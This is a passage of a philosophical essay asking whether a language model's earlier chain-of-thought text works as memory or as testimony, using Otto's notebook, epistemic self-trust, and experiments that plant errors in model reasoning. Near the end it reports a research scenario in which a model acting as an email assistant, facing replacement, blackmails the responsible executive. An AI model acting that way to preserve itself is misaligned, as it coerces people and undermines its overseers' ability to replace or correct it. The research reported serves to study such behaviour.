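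Buckner doesn't think that a language model by itself is the kind of agent that could have inner speech. Among other things, it lacks lasting goals and memories that carry over between chats. If you insult a chatbot, it may reply with an angry emoji. If you then delete the insult, no trace of the quarrel remains, and if you replace the angry emoji with a happy one, the chatbot continues as if it had enjoyed a joke. He says that this fits models such as GPT-3 better than more recent systems with extra components.

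If someone removed an insult from Otto's notebook, Otto might still feel hurt without knowing why. In Buckner's chatbot, whatever corresponds to the hurt disappears when the text is deleted. This could mean either that the text is part of the chatbot's mind or that the chatbot has no mind.

### Larger and smaller minds

Barnett adds to Otto's story. On Monday someone Otto trusts tells him where the museum is, and he writes down both the address and who told him. By Tuesday he has forgotten both. On Wednesday he looks up the address without checking who gave it to him.

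Suppose Clark and Chalmers are right and Otto believes on Tuesday that the museum is on 53rd Street. His reason can't be that the address is in his notebook, because he hasn't looked yet, and it is implausible that he has no reason. Barnett concludes that his reason must be what the trusted person told him, and that this is still his reason on Wednesday, unless his reasons change when he opens the notebook. The notebook then keeps a belief together with its reason, as memory does. Barnett doubts that the notebook works like a belief, so he accepts only that if Otto's mind includes the notebook, then reading it is like remembering for purposes of justification.

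Minds could also be smaller than we usually suppose. Descartes thought most memories were folds in the brain, outside the mind, which the mind had to consult. Pollock rejects Descartes's division between mind and body, but Barnett thinks Pollock's diary model makes the mind almost as small, because it counts only present thoughts as a person's reasons. On that model, even remembering is like reading a diary. Clark and Chalmers say anyone who consistently denies that Otto's notebook is part of him would similarly have to shrink the self to a bundle of momentary states.

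Barnett does not discuss language models, so applying his conditional to them is an inference. If the text is inside the reasoner, the total inherits whatever support the earlier calculation gave 282. If it is outside, the reasoner needs its own grounds for trusting such lines. Whether the text is inside or outside depends on what the reasoner is.

### Four possible reasoners

**The single pass.** Nobody seems to argue outright that a single pass is the reasoner, but common descriptions of language models suggest it. Levy and colleagues speak of stateless cycles. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls models stateless generators whose continuity has to be reconstructed each time, though this describes whole requests to a model, which involve many passes. If the pass is the reasoner, the mind is as small as it can be, the text comes from outside it, and using 282 is like reading a diary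 or hearing a report. The pass then needs its own grounds for relying on the line, and these can only come from what training has built into the network.

A view that counts only present thought may have to treat a server that uses a cache differently from one that doesn't, although they compute the same thing and produce the same text. Without a cache, each pass repeats the computation behind the earlier tokens, so one could say that it has the reasons for 282 in its own present thinking. With a cache, the pass looks up the results. It is hard to believe that caching, a way of saving time, could change what justifies the total.

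**The running conversation.** Chalmers defends this candidate, since he ties his virtual entities to the memory of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports his comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Machines around the world run the cart, but it remains one cart, and a virtual interlocutor could persist in the same way. On this view the text is part of the reasoner, so continuing from 282 is like remembering it, and if 282 was a lucky guess, it gives the total no support.

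But the thread also contains whatever the user wrote. If a user types "47 × 6 is 292, I think", the thread doesn't automatically believe it. Inga's memory also holds both things she worked out and things people told her, and she can usually tell which is which. The thread can remember that the user said 292, but its warrant for believing that figure would have to come from testimony. So even on this view, the memory answer applies only to the text the model wrote, and something has to mark which text that is.

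The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed while the model writes. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Shanahan (2025) describing a view that ties selfhood to the underlying model, which runs as many instances at once. He describes the view more than he argues for it, and adds that each instance is also a candidate for selfhood. The post also quotes Jonathan Birch (2025), who points out that the same few processes that produce one user's chatbot "friend" may be producing millions of other characters for other people.

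These conversations share no text. In Otto's terms, the weights are like a man in a thousand rooms at once, with a different notebook in each and no way to see the others. Suppose 1,000 users ask for 47 × 6, and the probabilities are 0.55 for 282 and 0.30 for 292, as before. At a temperature of 1, about 550 of the texts will contain 282 and about 300 will contain 292. If all these texts were part of one mind, that mind would believe both answers at once, along with a few others. It makes more sense to treat each text as a note, outside the weights, that the reasoner left for itself in one room. Relying on the note is then like taking one's own testimony. If training rewarded correct final answers, the weights may contain something like a record of how reliable such notes have been, although the model can't cite it. The memory would be what training stored in the weights, such as that 7 ×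 6 is 42.

A chatbot usually writes as a particular character, such as a helpful assistant. In 2026, some philosophers used Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern to argue that attributing mental states to these characters is essential for predicting efficiently how a conversation will go, and that this is a good enough reason to say the characters have them. They place the character in the conversation instead of the network, so it can survive a move from one machine to another. If the reasoning text is written in the character's voice, then it is part of the character, and relying on 282 is like remembering.

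The character may remember things that never happened, though. Suppose the reply begins "I checked this carefully yesterday: 47 × 6 = 292." In the story, the character remembers checking, but no check took place, so the memory can't give 292 any real support. Some reasoning text isn't the character's. A model writing dialogue for a careless clerk may reason that the clerk should get the answer wrong, and then make him say 292. That reasoning is more like an author's plan than like anything the clerk could remember or be told.

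### Where the conditional could fail

Barnett's argument is about beliefs and the reasons for them. If a language model has neither, as some philosophers think, there is no mind to extend or contract, and only the weaker reading of the question remains. Someone could answer the question on that reading by counting errors, without deciding who the reasoner is.

A second difficulty is that the conditional implies only that Otto is like someone with an ordinary memory, and people with ordinary memories can forget their reasons for a belief. Barnett's Otto wrote down who told him about the museum. Suppose instead that he had written only the address, and had also written down a theatre's address that a hoaxer gave him. Nothing in his head or his notebook now favours one entry over the other. If the notebook is memory and memory preserves justification, he is justified in believing the museum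 entry but not the theatre entry. But Barnett rejects that kind of verdict for two entries in an old diary. A running conversation is in Otto's position here only when a line such as "47 × 6 = 282" appears without its working, and not even then if recomputing the activations counts as having the reasons.

Clark and Chalmers also allow that other people can be part of someone's memory. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered names for him at crowded gatherings. If she was part of his memory, then he was both remembering a name and hearing it from her when she told him. The conditional would make her reasons his, so her carelessness could leave him unjustified even though he had no sign of it. Barnett rejects that result for ordinary testimony, so he would need to say why it is acceptable for a couple who are close enough. Clark and Chalmers add that in some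 intermediate cases there may be no definite answer about whether someone has an extended belief, so the conditional gives no definite answer in those cases either.

Barnett thinks that justification depends on what a person's reasons are, but he allows us to revise our view of the mind to fit our judgements about justification. So if we are sure that a lucky 282 gives the total no support, we have a reason to place the text inside the reasoner, as Chalmers's view does. We have a reason to place it outside if we think that a system with a good record may use the line however it got there.

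## A person deciding how far to trust an opinion she held last year

A good record can support an opinion no matter who held it, so does it matter that an opinion used to be one's own? Suppose Ruth dates old maps for a library. Last year she studied a map of Amsterdam carefully and wrote on a card that it dated from before 1650. She has since forgotten the map and her reasons. Beside her card is one by her colleague Tomas, who studied the map separately and decided it dated from after 1650. Ruth has to write a catalogue entry today, and she can't get to the map.

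She may feel that her own card should count for more. She would be at fault if she had written it carelessly, which is what matters on the responsibility account, but her responsibility for the card doesn't affect how likely it is to be right.

### Trusting oneself and trusting others

Nobody can show that her own mind is reliable without using it. Ruth could have an optician test her eyes, but she would need her eyes or ears to learn the result. In the conclusion of *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), Foley says that philosophers who looked for a guarantee of reliability have failed to find one, which leaves people with a basic trust in their own faculties.

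Foley argues that trusting oneself commits a person to trusting others. Ruth got most of her opinions from parents, teachers and books, and her mind works much as theirs do. If people in general were hopeless at forming opinions, she would be too, so she can't consistently trust herself and give no weight to anyone else's opinions. The same argument applies to her past self, because her current opinions grew out of those she had last year. In a later chapter, *Self-Trust*, he describes this trust as radiating outward from oneself.

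So far Ruth has some reason to believe each card. But Foley also gives priority to a person's current opinions. If someone already has a view on a question, a conflicting opinion gives her no reason to change it unless she has a special reason to think its holder is better placed to judge. This priority doesn't favor Ruth's own card, because she no longer has a view about the map. If she had forgotten her reasons but still believed the map was from before 1650, she could have disregarded Tomas's card. It seems odd that this should depend on whether she happened to forget her conclusion along with her reasons.

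Linda Zagzebski makes a similar argument in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She thinks a person who notices that she has no proof her faculties are reliable should go on trusting them and be conscientious, which means using them as well as she can to reach the truth. If Ruth trusts her own judgement because she is conscientious, and can see that Tomas is equally conscientious, she would be inconsistent not to trust his. Zagzebski adds that if Ruth conscientiously judges that she would do better by following Tomas than by working the question out herself, his view should replace her own reasons instead of being added to them.

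Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, rejects the step from trusting oneself to trusting other people. She thinks there is no presumption in anyone's favour, and that people have to find out by observation whom to trust and when. On this view, Ruth would need to know something about Tomas's work before giving his card any weight. It is less clear why she wouldn't also need to know something about her own work last year, though she probably knows a fair amount about both.

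In *Trust and Diachronic Agency* (2003), Hinchman argues that someone who carries out an intention without deciding afresh is trusting the earlier self who formed it. Following an untrustworthy earlier self is no more reasonable than taking an untrustworthy person's advice. But distrust also needs a basis, so Ruth may act on last year's plans until something counts against them. Hinchman writes about intentions, so extending his view to opinions is an inference. If the extension works, it gives Ruth a reason to rely on her card, but it doesn't explain why she should prefer her card to Tomas's.

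Foley's argument applies fairly well to a language model, although he didn't have models in mind. A later pass can rely only on the network, which also produced "47 × 6 = 282". Any reason to rely on what the network computes now is therefore some reason to rely on what it computed a moment ago. The weights haven't changed between the two passes, whereas Ruth's mind has changed in a year. The random draw weakens the argument, because the program may have picked 292 when the network favoured 282.

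### Swapping beliefs about fish

Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, argues that people shouldn't favour their own opinions, past or present. He starts with Harman's principle that a person may go on believing something unless she has a special reason not to. Christensen believes that India has more people than the United States but can't remember how he learned it. He agrees that he should keep the belief, but only because he has evidence that he acquired it reliably. He went to school, he reads newspapers, his family has connections with India, and nobody laughs at his geography. If he believed on a whim that his wife's unborn baby was a girl, already having the belief would give him no reason to keep it.

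A defender of Harman can reply that the whim is a special reason for doubt. Christensen therefore needs a case in which someone has no reason to doubt any particular belief but could still reasonably change one. He imagines a device that scans your brain and another person's, finds a proposition about fish on which you disagree, and replaces your belief with theirs. You never learn in advance which belief will change. Christensen thinks it would be rational to use the device with an expert on fish and irrational to use it with someone who knows less about fish than you do. If the other person is equally well informed, he thinks it makes no difference whether you use it, whereas you would have a reason not to if your own beliefs deserved even a little extra weight for being yours.

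He draws a general principle from this, Epistemic Impartiality, that a person's opinions get no special status in what she should believe just because they are hers. People rely mostly on their own opinions because they often have nothing else to go on, but he calls this "an artifact of access, not proof of partiality".

Christensen himself discusses several of the example's problems. Someone might think it worse to take on a false belief than to stay in error by doing nothing. He answers with a version in which the device runs unless you stop it, so that doing nothing changes the belief. Replacing one belief may also make it clash with others, so he limits the device to isolated, memorised facts, such as the number of species of trout. A user who remembers her old belief also has some evidence against the new one, and he can't fully remove this difficulty. He thinks that our first reaction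 to the case still counts.

Ruth's case avoids these difficulties, because she has two cards and no belief to replace. On Christensen's view she should ask only how reliable each card is. Suppose that, before anyone looked, the two dates were equally likely, that she and Tomas each answer such questions correctly 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The cards then cancel out, and her confidence that the map is from before 1650 should be 0.5. If Tomas were right only 70% of the time, it should be

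(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Her card would now count for more, but only because her record is better. A card from a stranger with the same record would count for just as much.

Foley gives priority to a person's current opinions because people have to settle disagreements from their current point of view. Christensen accepts that they have to, but denies that this forces them to favour their current opinions. Foley himself allows people to defer to someone they think more reliable, and they make that decision from their current point of view too. Christensen seems right, since a judge has to use her own mind to decide a case but can still rule against her own earlier decision.

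### One person at different times

Impartiality leaves open whether a person's beliefs at different times have to fit together. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) begins with Fickle Frank, a physicist who is sure at breakfast that there are many universes, switches to another interpretation of quantum mechanics by mid-morning, and changes his mind twice more by afternoon tea, all without learning anything new. Physicists at a conference in Frankfurt also disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, but nobody would call them irrational for that. The comparison may suggest that people must agree with themselves over time, even though they needn't agree with one another.

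Hedden thinks the physicists differ from Frank in their evidence. They have read different things and run different experiments, while Frank has the same evidence all day. On Hedden's view, if the physicists had the same evidence, they would have to agree too. This will persuade only readers who think that a body of evidence supports a single opinion. If reasonable people can differ on the same evidence, it is harder to say what is wrong with Frank unless his earlier opinions matter.

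Hedden holds that what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed at other times (Synchronicity). He also holds that your beliefs about your own past and future opinions should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's opinions (Impartiality). Impartiality resembles Christensen's principle. Sarah Moss defends a similar view to Hedden's in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015). On such views, Ruth's forgotten reasons can't support her card directly in the way that Burge's preserved reasons support a theorem, so she has to rely on the two cards and whatever she knows about the people who wrote them.

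Hedden argues from a case in which a teleporter scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates one exact copy of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden points out that we can know what each copy should believe without settling this, as long as we know what evidence each one has. Software can similarly copy a conversation to two servers and let both copies continue from "47 × 6 = 282". On a time-slice view, whether either copy may use 282 doesn't depend on which one continues the original conversation, but Barnett's account, applied to a model, makes the answer depend on where we draw the boundaries of the reasoner.

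One argument against the time-slice view is that people who change their minds without new evidence can lose money. Suppose Ruth is 80% sure on Monday that the map is from before 1650, and pays 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she is right. On Tuesday, having learned nothing new, she is only 50% sure and sells the ticket for 50 cents. She has lost 30 cents whatever the date of the map. But two people who disagree can lose money in the same way. If a bookmaker sells Ruth the ticket for 80 cents and buys an identical one for 20 cents from Tomas, who is 20% sure, Ruth and Tomas together lose 60 cents, yet we don't conclude that they have to agree.

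Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, credit Christensen with noticing that groups can lose in this way. They agree with him that there is no general pressure to keep one's beliefs consistent over time, but they think it exists in particular cases.

Podgorski objects in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that Hedden's arguments don't affect rules for processes such as reasoning, which take time. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that if there are such rules, they derive from rules about single moments. A model asked for 47 × 6 might write "40 × 6 = 240, 7 × 6 = 42" and then answer 240. The process has gone wrong, but we can identify the mistake from the last step alone, because the pass that wrote 240 had both numbers in its input and used only one. This example favours Hedden, though a calculation that left no trace in the text might not.

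### An earlier self as someone sending a message

Under the standard rule for changing one's mind, which philosophers call conditionalization, people should update on what they have just learned and keep the rest of their outlook. Ruth might think today that the map is 90% likely to be from before 1650 if its paper is Dutch. If she learns tomorrow only that the paper is Dutch, she should then be 90% sure that the map is from before 1650. The rule has trouble with opinions about the present moment. Last year's card might also have "on display today" written on it, but Ruth shouldn't conclude from this that the map is on display now.

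In *Updating as Communication* (2012), Moss proposes a rule for updating one's opinions as if one were receiving a message from one's earlier self. Ruth first works out what to think from what her earlier self tells her through memory, translating "today" into the date on which she thought it. She then adjusts for what she has learned since. She would do the same with a friend's letter from abroad saying that it was snowing.

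A language model's notes sometimes need this treatment, as the outdated notes about locked files that Mouseli and Moayedi describe show. A model following Moss's procedure would have read such a note as "unlocked at that point" and then accounted for the event that locked the file.

Moss's comparison makes memory look a lot like testimony, but her procedure doesn't settle whether people need independent grounds for trusting their memories. Philosophers still disagree about whether rules that apply at a single moment can replace conditionalization. According to *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, the most promising attempts fail, though another version might work.

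### Opinions one expects to have

Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle concerns future opinions instead of past ones. In the usual notation, with P0 for a person's present probabilities and P1 for her later ones,

P0(H, given that P1(H) = r) = r

Suppose a laboratory is going to test the map's paper tomorrow. If Ruth assumes that tomorrow she will be 90% sure the map is from before 1650, then on that assumption she should be 90% sure now. This is plausible because tomorrow she will know everything she knows today and the test result.

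Reflection is much less plausible when she expects to think badly. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would affect his judgement. If Ruth expects a hypnotist to convince her tomorrow that the map is a forgery, she has no reason to believe it now. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) links Reflection to van Fraassen's view that stating one's probability is a commitment, somewhat like a promise. On that view, someone who says she will be sure tomorrow but shouldn't be is undermining her own commitment. That might explain why the remark sounds odd, but it doesn't give Ruth a reason to trust the hypnotist.

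Luc Bovens repairs the Reflection principle by requiring, roughly, that your past or future self had good reason for the opinion. Christensen replies that if good reasons are what matter, another person's well-founded opinion should count just as much. Hedden likewise replaces Reflection with a rule to defer to anyone you take to be an expert. Your future self will often qualify, but only because she will know more than you do now.

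Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a backward-looking principle and finds that it doesn't exactly mirror van Fraassen's. Ruth's case suggests a possible reason. She expects tomorrow's self to know everything she knows now, but last year's self knew some things she has since forgotten and didn't know others she has since learned. She should defer to last year's self about how the map looked, which she has forgotten, but not about what she learned in March from a catalogue of Dutch maps.

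A language model is normally in a better position than Ruth, because its later passes still have access to the earlier text. When a first guess and a later calculation disagree, the calculation normally deserves more weight, unless something in the text between them has distorted the model's judgment, such as a false claim it has come to accept.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even if Ruth gives her card no special weight, she can still count it twice, like a model that takes its own earlier line for a second person's confirmation. Suppose again that her method is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand. If she merely remembers the answer it gave, her confidence should stay at 0.80. Now suppose that Tomas, who is equally skilled and makes independent mistakes, agrees with her. The probability that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64,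 and the probability that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so her confidence should rise to

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

If her second source shares all the errors of the first, it will agree with the first answer whether that answer is right or wrong, so its agreement should leave her confidence at 0.80. Two newspapers that print the same agency report agree in this way.

Foley argues that Ruth can trust her past self because they have much the same mind. But for the same reason, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so her past self's agreement with her present opinion usually adds less support than an equally skilled stranger's would. Christensen's principle lets her take into account that an opinion used to be hers, because she is judging how independent the two opinions are and not favouring anyone.

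Suppose Ruth does get to see the map again and decides once more that it dates from before 1650. She now has two opinions of her own against one from Tomas. If she treats all three as independent, her confidence will be

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.128 / 0.160 = 0.80

But if she was bound to repeat any mistake she made last year, her two opinions count as only one, and her confidence should be 0.5. She has favoured herself over him by counting them as two, even though she gave neither opinion more weight than his.

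A language model can make the same mistake in an extreme form, because its passes share the same weights. If it treated its first answer and nine repetitions of it as ten independent witnesses, it would put the odds on the answer at more than a million to one (ten 4s multiplied together), when they should remain 4 to 1. The earlier text can still be called testimony, but it comes from one witness however often it is repeated. The mistake would be particularly harmful if a user with an independent calculation disagreed, because the model would be using copies of one calculation to outvote her. Experiments can show whether models favour their own answers.

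### When a second look adds something

A model can also answer a question again without seeing its first answer. This usually gives more information than rereading, because the random draw may come out differently, but less than an independent opinion. Suppose the model faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It always gets the same 600 right and the same 100 wrong, and on the other 300 it is right two times in three, so it is right 80% of the time overall. If it answers every question twice, both answers will be right about 733 times and both wrong about 133 times. An answer it gives twice is therefore right with probability 733/867, or about 0.85, compared with 0.94 for an answer given by two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. When the two answers differ, the question must be one of the 300 that the model answers inconsistently.

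Checking an answer can add much more, because some answers are easier to verify than to find. Ruth may have spent days last year finding which of several hundred paper mills used the watermark on the map. If her card names the mill, she can check it in a minute by comparing the watermark with a picture in a reference book. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 also takes some searching, but once a model has written "83 × 97", it can multiply them in a later pass or two.

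Suppose that a model finds the right pair 80% of the time, and that its check passes 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The probability that an answer is right once it has passed is

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.792 / 0.802 ≈ 0.99

If the answer fails the check, the probability that it is correct falls to about 0.04. Using the same weights to find and check the answer matters only if they tend to fail at both on the same problems. If the check passed 90% of wrong answers, passing it would raise the probability only from 0.80 to about 0.81.

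Some checks of the line "47 × 6 = 282" would catch errors that others miss. Since 7 × 6 ends in 2, the product must end in 2, but the wrong answer 292 also ends in 2. Another old test is to add up each number's digits until one digit remains. The digits of 47 add up to 11, and those of 11 to 2. Multiplying 2 by 6 gives 12, whose digits add up to 3, so the digits of the product must also reduce to 3. The digits of 282 do, but those of 292 reduce to 4. The digit test would even help a network that had somehow learned that 7 × 6 is 52, because the test doesn't use that product. If the network split 47 into 40 and 7, it would get 240 + 52 = 292 every time, so repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

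## A reasoning model whose earlier text is changed midway

A model may not run the digit test on every product it writes, even though it could. Researchers can study how a model treats its earlier lines by stopping it partway through, changing a line and letting it continue.

In the running example, an experimenter stops the model after "47 × 80 = 3760" and "47 × 6 = 282", changes 282 to 292, and restarts it. If the model then writes 4052, its later passes used the changed digits. If it writes 4042 without comment, the result is harder to interpret. Perhaps the model can work out 47 × 86 without the lines, or perhaps the network detected the error. If it writes "Wait, 47 × 6 is 282" before giving 4042, it has compared the line with something else, such as a fresh calculation.

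### Mistakes planted in the working

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports early tests of this kind on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%.

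They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When they changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. This is the equivalent of writing 4052. These results are now dated because the model's reasoning averaged only four sentences, and current reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before answering, write far more.

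Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to do long multiplication and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, then changed single numbers in its working. In 8493 × 7, the units column gives 21, so the model carries 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model answered 59471 instead of 59451, as correct arithmetic with the new carry would give. Reducing the working to numbers and symbols hardly affected accuracy. They conclude that chain-of-thought tokens work like variables in a computer program, which uses whatever value a variable holds.

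The model sometimes ignored the changed number, usually because it had a shortcut. When computing 7967 × 1000, it adjusted the next digit after a changed carry but still wrote the original result for that line, apparently by copying 7967. So even a model trained to write out every carry didn't always need the carries.

### Easy and hard problems

Whether a model follows a changed step depends largely on how hard the problem is for that model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

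| Model | School maths problems | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Before any changes, Gemma was best at the school maths and worst at the puzzles. The type of change mattered much less than the type of problem. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, 3.9% of Gemma's continuations went wrong on the school problems and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. The puzzle figures are probably too high, because the scoring program misread some answers. In one random sample, human readers found that 24% of the puzzle continuations had gone wrong, compared with 44% under the automatic labels, but this was still more than on the other tests.

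The third model in the table imitates DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded results more likely. Jia and Mu think this training explains why the third model is harder to mislead, though they can't fully separate its effect from that of general ability.

They also tried to separate the models that silently ignored a changed step from those that openly corrected it. They used another language model as the judge, and the share it classed as silently ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions. Two human readers agreed with each other on almost every case.

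If a model can multiply two-digit numbers in a single pass, changing a line of its reasoning to the incorrect "47 × 6 = 292" may not affect its total. The same model would probably need its written steps to calculate 4738 × 8612, so a changed line there would be much more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

### Why 4052 doesn't settle the question

According to Levy and colleagues, treating tokens as state implies that "a change in the state will lead to a different process". They would therefore expect a wrong total, but the total would also be wrong if the earlier text served as memory or testimony. A mathematician hypnotised into remembering that 47 × 6 is 292 would get 4052, and so would a shopkeeper whose assistant told him it was 292. A pocket calculator with 292 stored in it would also give 4052, though it neither remembers anything nor trusts anyone in the relevant sense.

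A correct total doesn't settle the question either, because people can ignore what they remember and what others tell them.

We would learn more from knowing whether the model's reliance on a line varies with signs of how reliable the line's source is. On Hume's view, a hearer should always consider such signs, whereas Burge's mathematician considers them only when she has a special reason for doubt. We would also learn from knowing whether the model rechecks the line. If it multiplies 47 by 6 again, the new calculation supports the total, and the model has used the line at most to decide what to check.

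### A step marked as doubtful

Theron (2026) ran a test of the first kind in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asking four open models to solve maths problems and state their confidence after each step. At the 2,017 places where the models first went wrong, their average stated confidence was between 95% and 100%. Theron then replaced the confidence at the mistaken step with either 10% or 95% and let the models continue. They recovered more often with 10%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. But when Theron put 10% on a correct step, the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points.

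So the models' reliance on the text varies with a sign of its reliability, whether or not that sign is accurate, much as a juror might judge witnesses by how confident they sound. This doesn't show that the text is testimony, because people also trust a memory less when it feels uncertain, as Michaelian points out.

The size of a mistake is another possible sign. Jia and Mu changed some numbers by adding 1, some by doubling, and some by doubling and adding 3. These changes would turn 282 into 283, 564 and 567. A person might not notice 283, but 567 should surprise her, since even 50 × 6 is only 300. Yet on multi-step arithmetic, the rate at which the model went wrong differed by at most about four points across the three changes. Here the model seems to have used the numbers much as a program uses a variable.

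An experiment could better distinguish Hume's view from Burge's by giving the model a track record. The text might begin with twenty products from the same source, of which 20, 18, 15 or 10 are correct depending on the version, and then continue to "47 × 6 = 292". Hume's hearer would rely on that line less as the number of correct products fell. Burge's mathematician would keep relying on it until the record was bad enough to count as a special reason for doubt. The two patterns could be hard to tell apart, though, because two errors in twenty may already be such a reason.

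### Whether the model checks

Current reasoning models often recheck their earlier reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata changed the reasoning of nine open models in seven ways, on problems that all the models had solved. The changes included inserting wrong steps, made-up facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts. The smallest model recovered least well.

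About 15% of the sentences in the models' normal reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose sharply right after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. One model doubted a correct step that came from another model, then wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and explained why. The example doesn't show whether it doubted the step because the step wasn't its own.

Models can also recover without any sign of checking. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On school maths problems, the DeepSeek models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the error stayed in their reasoning, and they openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. In one example, the model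 concluded in its reasoning that the answer was $20, but then gave the correct answer, $18. Qwen3-4B openly recovered much more often, in about 43% of cases on these problems and 82% on a harder set.

Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or had solved the problems again from the question. The pattern remained when they used newly written problems and when they hid the question, so neither seems to explain it fully.

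Another possible explanation comes from how language models work. Changing 282 to 292 does not change the activations from which the earlier pass chose 282, and a later pass can still draw on them. The later pass is then like someone who finds 292 in her notebook but vaguely remembers 282, whereas someone merely told 292 has no such memory. This explanation is inferred from the mechanism, and the experiments don't test it separately. If it is right, some silent corrections would support the memory answer.

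### Mistakes the model made itself

The models recovered much less often from their own mistakes. On the school problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong result in its reasoning in 17.5% of cases. It still gave the right answer in 1.9% of all cases, or about one in nine of those with a wrong result. The other models recovered even less often.

The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a model makes its own mistakes mostly on problems it finds hard, while experimenters also planted errors in problems it could easily solve. Still, the difference fits the earlier point that a network is likely to miss its own mistakes. Theron's models were also about as confident in their mistaken steps as in their correct ones. So a model may catch 292 more easily when an experimenter put it there than when the network produced it through some habitual error.

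### Text the model would not have written

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that hand-made edits can misrepresent how much a model's text matters. They instead rerun the model many times from a chosen point and compare the runs in which it happens to write different things. In one scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that its company is about to replace it, and it can blackmail the executive responsible. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns changed the blackmail rate only slightly. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had written itself in reruns had larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

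In maths, the models ignored 9% of the handwritten sentences and 32% of the sentences from reruns. In the blackmail scenario, they ignored about 25% of the handwritten sentences and about 11% of those from reruns. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more receptive to handwritten sentences in maths because corrections there depend less on context.

Deleting a step can also give misleading results, because the model may write it again. If an experimenter removes "47 × 6 = 282", the model may well write the same equation on the next line. Macar and colleagues therefore keep rerunning the model until the deleted content does not reappear.

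In the running example, experimenters could rerun the model from "47 × 6 =" and keep the runs in which it writes 292 on its own. But these runs would contain the same text as an edited one, so the later passes would compute the same thing. The important factor for those passes is how unlikely the text was. In the earlier example, 292 had a probability of 0.30, so it is ordinary text for this model, unlike "3 + 4 = 6".

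This method has limits with arithmetic. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, distinguishes planning sentences, which start a calculation, from calculations that are necessary for the answer but whose results are already determined. If the model gives 282 a probability of 0.999, a thousand reruns will produce about one wrong product, so experimenters have to insert mistakes in such a line to study them.

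### Training as a ground for relying on earlier text

Reinforcement learning suggests why a later pass might be entitled to use an earlier line. The model writes many solutions, and training mainly reinforces those that end in the right answer, so ways of using earlier text that tend to produce right answers become more common. A later pass doesn't need to know this, since Burge requires only an ability that is reliable in normal conditions. For a language model, normal conditions would presumably be the kind of text it wrote during training.

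Suppose a model writes 1,000 lines like "47 × 6 = 282" and gets 980 right. If it relies on all of them, it will use the right number 980 times. If it rechecks every line, it might fix 18 of the 20 errors but change 3% of the right answers to wrong ones, leaving about 969 right numbers. Training that rewards right answers would therefore favour relying on the lines. But if someone changes every second line to a wrong number, relying on them gives only 490 right numbers, while rechecking gives about 934. So relying on earlier text, though justified when the text is the model's own, could be a bad policy when others have edited it.

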